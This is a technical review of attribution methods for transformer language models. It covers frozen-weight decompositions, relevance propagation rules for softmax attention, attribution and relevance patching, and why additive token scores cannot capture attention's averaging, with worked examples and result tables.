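Writing $f(x) = x^2$ as $(x)(x)$ and freezing the first factor at its current value, 3, gives $3x$. At $x = 3$, both the function and the frozen form equal 9. At $x = 3.1$, the function equals 9.61 and the frozen form equals 9.3, so the frozen form predicts a rise of 0.30 when the true rise is 0.61. The frozen form's slope is 3, half the function's slope of 6 at $x = 3$. The same ratio holds at any nonzero value where the factor is frozen.

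A term in an attention head is also a product, of a weight $a$ and a value $v$, and both depend on the input. A small change in the input changes the product by

$$d(av) = a\,dv + v\,da$$

and freezing the weight drops $v\,da$. For $x^2$ the two parts are equal, which is why exactly half goes missing. In a head, the missing part can be larger than the part that remains, or have the opposite sign.

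The activation ratio has a similar problem. GELU, the smooth activation function in BERT and GPT-2, gives 0.84 at $u = 1$, so the frozen ratio is 0.84, while the true slope is 1.08. At $u = -1$ the ratio is 0.16 and the true slope is −0.08, so raising the input raises the activation's output in the frozen MLP but slightly lowers it in the real one.

Exact sums don't give the effect of removing a token either. If two tokens supply 2 and 1 to $x$, the output $x^2$ is 9 and the frozen form divides it into 6 and 3. Removing the first token lowers the output by 8 and removing the second lowers it by 5. (Giving all 9 to the first token would add up just as well.)

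Atad and colleagues do analyse the error when the input changes. Leaving out the biases in the notation, their operator reproduces the model's output at the original input, $T(X) = F(X)$. If the input changes by $\epsilon$, they show that

$$\lVert T(X+\epsilon) - F(X+\epsilon) \rVert \le \lVert T \rVert\,\lVert \epsilon \rVert + \lVert F(X+\epsilon) - F(X) \rVert$$

The last term is the true change in the model's output, which is also the error from predicting no change. The bound therefore can't show that the operator predicts better than predicting no change would. In the example of $x^2$ at 3.1, the frozen form's error is 0.31 and predicting no change gives an error of 0.61, but the bound only guarantees that the frozen form's error is at most 0.91.

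The proof of this inequality uses only the exact match at $X$ and the triangle inequality, so it would work for any other matrix that gives the right output at $X$. TensorLens adds an explicit upper bound on $\lVert T \rVert$, but the bound is a product over all the layers, and the attention part of each layer's factor grows with the square root of the text's length. The approximation also improves slowly as the change shrinks. When $\epsilon$ becomes ten times smaller, the error of $3x$ becomes about ten times smaller, while the error of a tangent line becomes a hundred times smaller.

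For large changes, the frozen form can be more accurate than the tangent. When both approximate $x^2$ from $x = 3$, the tangent gives −3 at $x = 1$ and the frozen form gives 3, while the true value is 1. At $x = 0$, the frozen form is exact and the tangent is off by 9.

This might help to explain a test in which TensorLens did predict new inputs. Atad and colleagues took relations such as "a teacher works at a school", averaged the operator of the language model Pythia-1B over three examples and applied the average to new subjects. On most relations, the average matched the model's own answer more often than an earlier gradient-based linear method by Hernandez and colleagues. On some, such as occupation and age, both methods were close to chance. The comparison used input embeddings, but Hernandez and colleagues had developed their method for vectors from inside the model. The test also covered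 only cases where the correct answer was among the model's top 20 predictions.

### Which additions help in deletion tests

Like rank correlations, deletion tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't detect errors of scale. Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT-base by replacing the highest-ranked tokens with BERT's mask token and measuring how far the predicted class's probability fell. Besides SST-2, they used MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and HateXplain (hate speech). The figures are average drops over different shares of masked tokens, and higher is better.

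| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with MLP | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without MLP | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
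| DecompX without classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

(Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.)

DecompX clearly outperforms the other methods on all four datasets. When Modarressi and colleagues kept only each method's top 10% of tokens on SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.9% by 2.6 points with DecompX, 7.3 points with the next best contribution-based method, and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

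Including the classifier helps DecompX most on every dataset. Without it, DecompX does worse than ALTI on SST-2 and HateXplain, and worse than even GlobEnc on SST-2. Including the MLP helps considerably on three datasets but hardly at all on QNLI, and the biases make little difference to the ranking. Modarressi and colleagues also attribute a clear gain to using whole vectors instead of rollout. The fairest comparison in the table is between DecompX without its classifier and GlobEnc with the MLP. DecompX does better by 0.026 to 0.058 on three datasets and worse by 0.038 on SST-2.

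Including the classifier makes the scores specific to one class and gives each score a sign. Both help on this test because it tracks the probability of one class. A method without signs may start by masking words that count against the prediction, which can raise the probability. The gradient methods in this comparison also target a class, but Modarressi and colleagues used the length of each token's gradient vector, which discards the sign. Some of DecompX's lead over gradients may therefore come from that choice, and a signed gradient score would have been a stronger baseline.

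Atad and colleagues instead measured how much the model's last vector changed as they masked up to 30% of the input. They compared TensorLens with raw attention, value-weighted attention, value-weighted attention with the residual connection and normalisation, and GlobEnc's matrices, combining the layers by either rollout or a plain average. They didn't include DecompX or a random order. On ImageNet with the vision transformer DeiT-Base, TensorLens scored over 0.82 when it used the final vector as its target and 0.66 when it used norms, while every baseline stayed below 0.6. For BERT on IMDb, TensorLens scored 0.158 with the final vector and 0.101 with norms, and every baseline stayed below 0.09. The results for RoBERTa were similar.

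The table below gives the results for newer models and language models that predict the next token. The scale differs between models, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model and task | TensorLens, norm | TensorLens, final vector | Best rollout | Best plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, sentiment | 0.081 | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| Gemma3-270M, sentiment | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
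| Pythia-1B, next token | 3.708 | 3.603 | 0.306 | 3.708 |
| Pico-570M, next token | 0.222 | 0.223 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| Phi-1.5, next token | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.079 | 0.934 |

On next-token prediction, the full operator does no better than averaging value-weighted attention over heads and layers. Averaged raw attention comes close, with 3.483 for Pythia and 0.864 for Phi. Rollout does far worse than all of them, as expected from its bias towards early tokens. Choosing the predicted word as the target didn't help TensorLens. For Pythia, masking changed that word's probability by an average of 0.147, whether TensorLens used the word as the target or used norms. This version of the test counts rises and falls in probability equally, so getting the sign right doesn't improve the score.

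Atad and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict the next token rely mostly on nearby words, which would make many rankings score well. The Gemma result fits this explanation, because Gemma3 is also a left-to-right model but was tested on sentiment, and there TensorLens scored twice as high as the best baseline. If nearby words decide most next-token predictions, the next-token test can't distinguish a good account of the whole model from a preference for recent tokens. A ranking by distance alone would have been a useful baseline.

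## Passing importance back through the softmax

DecompX, TensorLens and similar decompositions treat the attention weights as constants, so they assign no importance to the queries and keys that produced those weights. An obvious remedy is to let the weights change and estimate the change from the slope of the softmax. This covers more of the model's computation, but it doesn't always predict the effect of removing a token more accurately.

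### How far the slope can be trusted

Suppose that, for one query position, the score $s_k$ changes slightly and the other scores stay the same. The weight on position $j$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_k} = a_j\,(\delta_{jk} - a_k)$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. A token's own weight rises with its score at the rate $a_j(1 - a_j)$, and the other weights fall by the same total amount.

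Softmax linearisation assumes that this rate stays the same however far the score moves. The table shows a two-token example in which the first token's score drops to 0.

| First score | Second score | Real fall in the first weight | Fall estimated from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 10 → 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| 10 → 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

The estimate is good when the score changes by 1. In the second row the softmax is saturated. The first weight starts at 0.99995, where its slope is only 0.000045, so the estimate is about a thousand times too small. In the third row both weights start at 0.5, where the slope is steepest, and the estimate implies a final weight of −2. Holding the weight fixed is about as bad as linearisation in the second row but much better in the third, where it is off by 0.5 and linearisation is off by 2.

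Masking a token moves its score to minus infinity, and a linear estimate is useless for an infinite change. Methods that rely on the slope must therefore use a finite change instead, such as moving the score to zero.

The slope does capture something that fixed weights miss. With $o$ for the head's output and $v_k$ for the value vector after the output matrix,

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_k} = a_k\,(v_k - o)$$

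which is the effect of masking token $k$, except that it lacks the division by $1 - a_k$. The difference is large for attention sinks, whose weights can be close to 1.

### Attention weighted by its gradient

In 2021 Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed a version of rollout that multiplies each attention weight by a gradient. Write $G_h$ for the gradient of the explained logit with respect to the attention matrix $A_h$ of head $h$. For each layer, the method computes

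$$\bar A = \operatorname{mean}_h \max(0,\; G_h \odot A_h), \qquad R_{\text{new}} = (I + \bar A)\,R_{\text{old}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $R$ starts as the identity matrix.

The gradient takes into account the value vectors and the logit being explained, both of which rollout ignores. A head's output is $\sum_j a_j v_j$, so if $g$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to that output, the gradient with respect to $a_j$ is $g \cdot v_j$. The product $a_j\,(g \cdot v_j)$ is the token's contribution to the output at fixed attention weights, $a_j v_j$, weighted by the logit's sensitivity to that output. A sink with a tiny value vector therefore gets a low score, and the scores for the "cat" logit can differ from those for the "dog" logit.

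$G_h$ measures how the logit responds to a layer's attention weights, not how those weights respond to the input, so gradient-weighted attention still doesn't explain where the weights came from. It does include the slopes of the softmaxes in *later* layers, since the gradient passes back through them. The method therefore treats the weights as constants in the last layer, while in earlier layers it holds the layer's own weights constant but differentiates through the later softmaxes.

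Setting negative products to zero also discards their signs, which Liu and colleagues had found useful. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that the method can therefore show only evidence for a prediction. Averaging the products over heads and multiplying them across layers also gives the method rollout's problem of reducing whole vectors to single numbers.

### Two rules for attention

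Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. The logit is the initial amount of "relevance", and each layer hands its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the amount that input $i$ added to output $j$. If two inputs add 6 and −2 to an output of 4, and the output has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and −2. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. In a purely linear network, this rule gives exactly the leave-one-out scores, as You and colleagues point out. Every nonlinear operation needs its own rule, and there are two main proposals for attention.

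CP-LRP (conservative propagation), which Ali, Schnake and colleagues published in 2022, holds the attention weights and the normalisation divisor fixed. All the relevance that reaches a head therefore goes to its value vectors, and none goes to the queries and keys. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the early implementation used LRP rules only in the attention blocks, not in the MLPs. Later implementations also use a rule that passes relevance unchanged from an activation function's output to its input, which is equivalent to freezing the activation ratio. With that rule, CP-LRP freezes the same three quantities as DecompX, so it should produce the same token contributions apart from the treatment of biases, but by calculating backwards instead of forwards.

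AttnLRP (Achtibat et al.) also passes relevance back through the attention weights. It first splits the relevance of each product $a_j v_j$ equally between the two factors. Applying the proportional rule to each factor separately would instead give both the full amount and double the total. Shapley values also give an equal split if an absent factor counts as zero, because the product is then zero unless both factors are present.

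The relevance of the weights then passes to the scores. For one query position,

$$R(s_j) = s_j \left( R(a_j) - a_j \sum_m R(a_m) \right)$$

which is the slope of the softmax multiplied by the score. Finally, AttnLRP divides each score's relevance equally between the query and the key.

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 and values of 3 and 1, their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 2.76. CP-LRP assigns 2.64 of this to the first value and 0.12 to the second. AttnLRP assigns half as much to each value, 1.32 and 0.06, and the other 1.38 to the weights. Only 0.21 of that 1.38 reaches the scores, all of it going to the first token's score. The remaining 1.17 stays in a constant term that belongs to neither token.

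Achtibat and colleagues defend this constant term because a softmax over $N$ tokens gives each token a weight of $1/N$ even when all scores are zero, so the scores can't be responsible for the whole weight. Earlier rules passed all the relevance back to the scores, which made the results unstable. A token with a score of zero still has a positive weight, and if it receives relevance for that weight, the next step has to divide by its score. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on LLaMa 2-7B, with a question about the height an Everest expedition reached, the relevance values ranged from $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$. With CP-LRP and AttnLRP, they stayed between −4 and 4.

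In a saturated head, $a_j$ is close to 1 for one token, and that token has nearly all the relevance of the weights. The two terms in the bracket then nearly cancel, so the scores receive almost no relevance. AttnLRP still explains such a head through its value vectors, much as CP-LRP does, but with only half the relevance.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing LRP methods for transformers also lose the relevance that belongs to a token's position, because they ignore the positional encoding, the part of the input that marks where each token is in the sequence.

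### Evidence in favour of AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by removing tokens or pixels in order of their scores, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest. Each figure below is the area between the two resulting logit curves, and higher is better.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7B, IMDb | LLaMa 2-7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
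| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with noise reduction | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Gradient times input linearises the whole model, including the softmaxes, and hardly beats random scores on LLaMa. Weighting the attention by its gradient turns rollout from worse than random into one of the better methods. AttnLRP ranks first in every test, but its lead on ImageNet comes almost entirely from a rule for linear layers that reduces noise by favouring positive contributions. When CP-LRP uses the same rule, AttnLRP's lead shrinks to 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax when passing importance back through vision transformers if speed matters.

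On LLaMa too, only part of the difference is due to attention. LLaMa's MLPs multiply one vector by another that acts as a gate, and AttnLRP and CP-LRP also treat these products differently. Switching only the attention rules from CP-LRP to AttnLRP raised the score from 1.72 to 2.09 on IMDb and from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia, about half of the total gain in each case.

A further test used Mixtral 8x7B, in which another softmax determines which of several MLPs process each token. For questions that the model had answered correctly from a passage, the top-ranked token was part of the answer in 50% of cases with CP-LRP and 96% with AttnLRP. The attention rules alone raised the figure from 50% to 70%. The test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because it assumes that the model relies on the answer's location in the text, as a person would.

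### Agreement with leave-one-out

You and colleagues tested the two LRP rules against leave-one-out scores and came to a less favourable view of AttnLRP. Part of their criticism concerns the equal split. Take the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. A network can compute it in two ways:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computed as $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
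| Equal split, computed as $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first version, $x_3$ gets half of the 24 and the other two share the rest. In the second, $x_1$ gets half. Both versions compute the same function, so an explanation of it shouldn't depend on the order of multiplication. Researchers call this requirement *implementation invariance*.

To see whether the problem arises in a trained network, You and colleagues built a small attention model without a softmax. Its output is the product of queries, keys and values, $QK^\top V$, which can be computed as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$. They trained it on MNIST images of handwritten digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, and it classified 85% of them correctly. The two versions shared the same weights and gave the same outputs, but AttnLRP's scores for one correlated at only 0.79 with its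 scores for the other, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so implementation invariance doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

The correlation of −0.37 is surprising, since a single pixel out of 196 should usually change a smooth function like this one only a little, and gradients approximate small changes well. You and colleagues divided each image's scores by their total before comparing them. A negative total would reverse the sign of the correlation, which could partly explain the result.

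In a real transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, which prevents regrouping them this way. You et al. think ordinary attention may also violate implementation invariance, but their experiment doesn't show it.

Their test on BERT-base is more directly relevant. They used versions of the model trained to classify the sentiment of SST sentences and IMDb reviews. They masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between these changes and each method's scores.

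| Method | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

On SST, ignoring the softmax more than doubles the correlation. This is surprising because masking a token directly changes the attention weights in every layer, and CP-LRP leaves that change out. On IMDb, the two rules are practically tied. You et al. suggest that the longer texts contain more correlated features, which may make the effect of a single removal harder to predict. Even the best correlation, 0.52, corresponds to only about 27% of the variance. However, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on a deletion test on SST, so the ranking depends on the test.

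You and colleagues then held the weights fixed in some layers and used AttnLRP's rules in the others:

| Layers with fixed weights | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

They conclude that fixing the weights helps most in the middle and later layers. The SST figures clearly support this, and fixing only the last six layers works slightly better than fixing all twelve. The IMDb figures support it less well. The best results there come from fixing the first seven to nine layers, and fixing only the last two makes the correlation worse, though all the differences are small.

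You et al. acknowledge that they studied only a toy example, a simple linear attention network, and BERT, with one set of LRP rules. They warn that masking tokens may give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. They offer no fix, but suggest that treating a larger part of the attention block as a single operation might reduce both the dependence on grouping and the error from linearising the softmax.

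### Why leaving out the softmax can work better

An explanation can improve when it ignores part of the model, because a bad estimate of an effect can be further from the truth than an estimate of zero, as in the earlier example with two scores of 10. You et al. describe the same situation, in which scores are large but similar, the weights look even, and the slope at that point poorly predicts the effect of removing a token. They report that attention is flatter in several of BERT's middle and later layers. Saturation is less likely to explain the gap between the two methods, because in a saturated head AttnLRP passes almost nothing to the scores anyway.

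They also mention a bias unrelated to large changes. If all scores are equal, the softmax gives equal weights by default, and LRP spreads relevance evenly over tokens that may have no effect.

The sign of the scores causes another problem. AttnLRP multiplies the slope by the score, which estimates the effect of moving the score to zero. If a token's score is positive, this move lowers its weight, as removing the token would, but if the score is negative, the move raises its weight. The example with values of 3 and 1 shows how much this matters. All three pairs of scores below give the same weights and the same output, because the weights depend only on the difference between the scores.

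| Scores | Relevance of the first score | Relevance of the second score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0.42 | −0.21 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| −2 and −4 | −0.21 | 0.42 |

Masking the first token lowers the output by 1.76, and masking the second raises it by 0.24. The relevance has the right signs in the first row and the wrong signs in the last. CP-LRP also gets the second token wrong, giving it a small positive relevance, but its error doesn't depend on where the scores lie relative to zero.

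The equal split may also contribute. Each time information passes through a head by the value route, AttnLRP gives it half as much relevance as CP-LRP does. A word whose information passes through three heads in a row keeps an eighth of its relevance along that path, while information that stays in the residual stream loses none. If enough relevance doesn't return through the attention scores, the method will undervalue words that reach the output in several steps. The BERT experiment can't separate this effect from the error in the softmax rule, because switching to CP-LRP removes both. A version that gave the values their full relevance and also passed relevance through the softmax would help separate them, although its relevance would no longer add up to the logit.

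Changes in the attention weights can still matter, but a linear estimate of them made at a single point can add more error than it removes. Integrated gradients avoids this problem in the two-score example because it averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 10 and gets the full change of 0.5. But it did badly on BERT. For a text, the path starts at a blank input and passes through mixtures of blank and real embeddings that the model never saw in training, and the gradients there may be a poor guide to what happens when one word is missing.

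### Attribution patching

The same problem arises when researchers look for important parts of a model instead of important words. Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation it tests. For example, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion MLP neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per position (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

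Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all of these effects at once. Let $n$ be an activation on the original prompt, $n'$ its value on the other prompt, and $L$ the measure of the model's behaviour. The estimated effect of replacing $n$ by $n'$ is

$$\hat I(n) = (n' - n) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

This takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass for the gradients. In effect, it replaces the rest of the model, including every later softmax, with its linear approximation at the original prompt.

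Kramár and colleagues looked for activations that attribution patching wrongly ranks as unimportant. In one example, they compared the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" with a version about Beijing in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. Many queries and keys had a large effect when actually patched but a low estimated rank. Patching them often changed the attention weights a lot, which suggests saturation. When only one key changes, its weight is an S-shaped function of its score, and a tangent at the flat end of the curve misses the steep middle.

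Their remedy is to compute the new attention weights exactly. For a patched query, this means combining the new query with the original keys, applying the softmax to get weights $a_j'$, and using the gradient only from there on:

$$\hat I = \sum_j (a_j' - a_j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}$$

In the example with scores of 10 and 0, if a new key lowers the first score to 0, this formula uses the true change in the first weight, −0.5, instead of the slope's estimate of −0.0005. The step from the weights to the head's output is linear, so it adds no error, and only the layers after the head are still approximated. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two more runs of the model.

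But this correction applies only to a head whose query or key is patched directly. If the patched activation is the output of an earlier head or MLP, the estimate of its effect on later attention weights still uses the slope of the softmax. One example is the influence of the S-Inhibition heads on the Name Movers in indirect object identification.

Attribution patching can also miss an activation whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Suppose an activation raises the logit by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. If a blocked layer carried one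 of the cancelling effects, the other shows up in the average.

Among three neurons recovered by this correction, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*. They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting the runs needed to find and confirm the activations with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives, which patch activations one by one, in blocks or in random groups. On single pairs of prompts, AtP\* usually needed even fewer. Averaging over many pairs reduced the problem of cancellation, so in that case they recommend only the softmax correction for attention and plain attribution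 patching for neurons. The methods were only somewhat less effective when the pair was two unrelated passages of text.

These results concern the ranking of the activations. Kramár and colleagues didn't measure how closely the estimated sizes match the true effects, and they ignored false alarms because a researcher can rule those out by patching the top candidates. AtP\* can still miss something important, so they added a check that patches random groups of the remaining activations to put an upper limit on the size of a missed effect. The results support using AtP\* to choose candidates for patching, but not treating its estimates as the effects themselves.

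### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference $n' - n$ in the formula but replaces the gradient with the coefficient that LRP would use to pass relevance back to $n$. It follows CP-LRP in treating the attention weights as constants, and also holds the normalisation divisor and the activation ratio constant. For gated MLPs it uses the equal split. It takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

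A test on indirect object identification compared attribution patching and relevance patching with true activation patching, using 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names trade places. It covered three sizes of GPT-2, two Pythia models, two Qwen2 models and Gemma2-2B. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching had the higher correlation across the models, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

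The failure of ordinary gradients here is less surprising because Nanda had already suspected that attribution patching would do worse on whole layers than on single neurons. Replacing a larger part of the model makes a bigger change, and the linear approximation is accurate only for small changes. He also recommended holding the normalisation divisor fixed in such cases. Relevance patching does this but also freezes several other things, so we can't tell how much of the overall improvement is due to the attention weights. The correlation of 0.956 also doesn't measure whether the estimates have the right size.

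Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to find small sets of internal features that handle subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Those sets reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as sets found with integrated gradients, which needs many more gradient computations.

Holding the attention weights fixed sets the coefficient for every query and key to zero, a drawback that doesn't show up in the MLP results. Relevance patching can't rank queries or keys, so it gives no estimate of their relative importance, whereas AtP\* estimates their effects with an exact softmax. Relevance patching also misses the S-Inhibition heads' influence on the Name Movers. Attention outputs are therefore the hardest test of the method on this task, and its advantage over attribution patching was smaller there.

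## Why one additive score per token cannot reproduce softmax attention

The token explanations described so far compute their scores differently, but nearly all of them give each token a single number. People naturally read these numbers as predictions that removing a token with a score of 2 will lower the output by 2, and that removing two tokens will lower it by the sum of their scores. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that no choice of scores can make these predictions correct in general, because attention computes an average and additive scores describe a sum.

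### Repeating one word

An additive model gives every token a weight and adds the weights up:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $w_i(t)$ is the weight of token $t$ at position $i$. In a linear model, the simplest case, a token has the same weight at every position. For a classifier that separates positive from negative reviews, $F$ is the log odds, which is the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative".

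Some explanation methods fit an additive model directly. LIME, for example, runs the classifier on many copies of a text with random words removed, then fits the weights that best predict the results. Leemann and colleagues also treat SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and relevance propagation as additive models, because one would add up their scores to predict the effect of removing words.

The proof uses texts that repeat a single word, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on. Suppose the transformer has no positional embeddings, the vectors that mark where each token stands. Every position then starts with the same vector, so every position has the same value vector $v$ and the same attention score. With $k$ copies, each attention weight is $1/k$, and the head's output is

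$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, v = v$$

for every $k$. The residual connection adds the same embedding each time, and the rest of the layer works on one position at a time, so the classifier gets the same input whether the text has one "perfect" or twenty. An additive model has to change by $w_k(\text{perfect})$ when the $k$-th copy arrives. The two can agree only if that weight is zero. Since the same goes for every word and every position after the first, such a transformer can match only those additive models that are constant or depend on nothing but the first token.

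Adding heads doesn't make the output depend on $k$, because each head returns its own $v$ at every length. Adding layers doesn't either. After the first layer, all positions hold the same vector, which doesn't depend on $k$, so the same argument applies to the second layer. Causal masking only changes how many identical vectors a position averages.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument about counting. Repeating a text doubles every count but leaves softmax attention's average unchanged, because the average depends on the proportions of the tokens and not their number. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives the example of "10" and "1100", which attention cannot distinguish without positions or a causal mask.

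### Start tokens, positions and fixed lengths

Real transformers violate the proof's assumptions in several ways. BERT puts a special classification token in front of every text, and Leemann and colleagues treat it as an ordinary token. But a text with this token followed by "perfect perfect" does not consist of one repeated token. If all the scores are equal, the weight on the start token falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 as the word is repeated, and later layers can compute the length from it. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses this in a construction where uniform attention yields a count divided by the length including the start token. In a trained model without positional embeddings, *Contextual Counting* (2024) found that the start token acted as a constant term next to the tokens being counted. Positional embeddings can also reveal the length.

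So the strict impossibility doesn't cover BERT or GPT-2 as people use them. The remaining claim is that the MLP after the attention layer would have difficulty turning an average back into a sum, which requires undoing the softmax's division. Leemann and colleagues argue that a realistic MLP can't do this, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length and a network of BERT's size can't store that many input–output pairs.

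I think this overstates the problem. The sum is the average times the length, so the MLP doesn't need to store every text separately. Yehudai and colleagues studied a closely related task, recovering a count $c$ from an attention weight of $1/c$. They prove that the MLP's width has to grow in proportion to the context length. Their construction uses four neurons per possible count, or 120 for texts of up to 30 tokens, while each of BERT's MLPs has 3,072. An additive model needs somewhat more neurons, because both the average and the length vary. The required width is a real obstacle for very long texts, but for short ones it matters more what the model learns in training.

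If all texts have the same length, softmax attention can represent an additive function. Uniform attention over $n$ tokens gives the average of their values, and the next matrix can multiply it by $n$ to get the sum. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer with positional embeddings and 760 parameters to compute $a + b$ or $a - b$ for integers from −9 to 9. The model reached an error near zero, even on pairs it hadn't seen. Once the sign is given, the answer is an additive function of the two numbers. Many explanation methods also keep the length fixed by replacing words with a mask token instead of deleting them, but the mask token has its own key and value, so it still affects the attention weights.

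The theorem also concerns exact equality over all texts, while an explanation usually has to describe the model only near one text. An additive model can always be exact for single removals if each token's weight equals its leave-one-out effect and $b$ is chosen to make the total correct. Errors can appear only when two or more tokens are removed together, as in the earlier three-token example, where the joint effect was almost three times the sum of the separate effects. The proof does not estimate how large these errors are for ordinary texts.

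An additive fit to a single text can also be informative without being exact. In an example review from *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, LIME's additive fit correctly gave the word "questionable" a negative score, whereas "popular" had the largest attention weight.

### Training on an additive rule

To find out what transformers learn in practice, Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial reviews whose labels followed a linear rule. Each review was a random string of up to 30 words from a ten-word vocabulary. "Perfect" had a weight of 1.5, "best" 1.0 and "good" 0.6; "worst", "bad" and "ok" had the matching negative weights, and the other four words had a weight of 0. The sum of a review's weights gave the log odds of a positive label, and the label was drawn at random with the corresponding probability.

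The models were then given inputs that repeated "perfect" more and more times. The true log odds rise by 1.5 with each repetition, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, regardless of the number of layers. Simple fully connected networks followed this increase fairly well. All the transformers had their usual positional embeddings, so they had the information they needed but didn't use it.

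However, the test is unusual. Only one word in twenty was "perfect", so the models had almost never seen ten in a row, and the result is better evidence of how they extrapolate than of how they behave on typical texts.

A four-layer BERT gave log odds of 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect". An additive model can reproduce this only if "perfect" in second position has a weight of zero. BERT also gave −2.6 for "worst", so the additive model has to predict −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT gave 0.0.

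Leemann and colleagues also computed SHAP values for the repeated word, "perfect". For BERT and GPT-2, these were above the true weight of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones, as expected when more copies share a constant output. They count this as a failure to recover the rule behind the data, but the values may still describe the models accurately, because the models hadn't learned the rule. Even so, a score computed for "perfect" in one text is a poor guide to its effect in a text of another length.

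### SLALOM: a value and an importance

Their alternative, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM), gives each token two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and combines them as an attention head would:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

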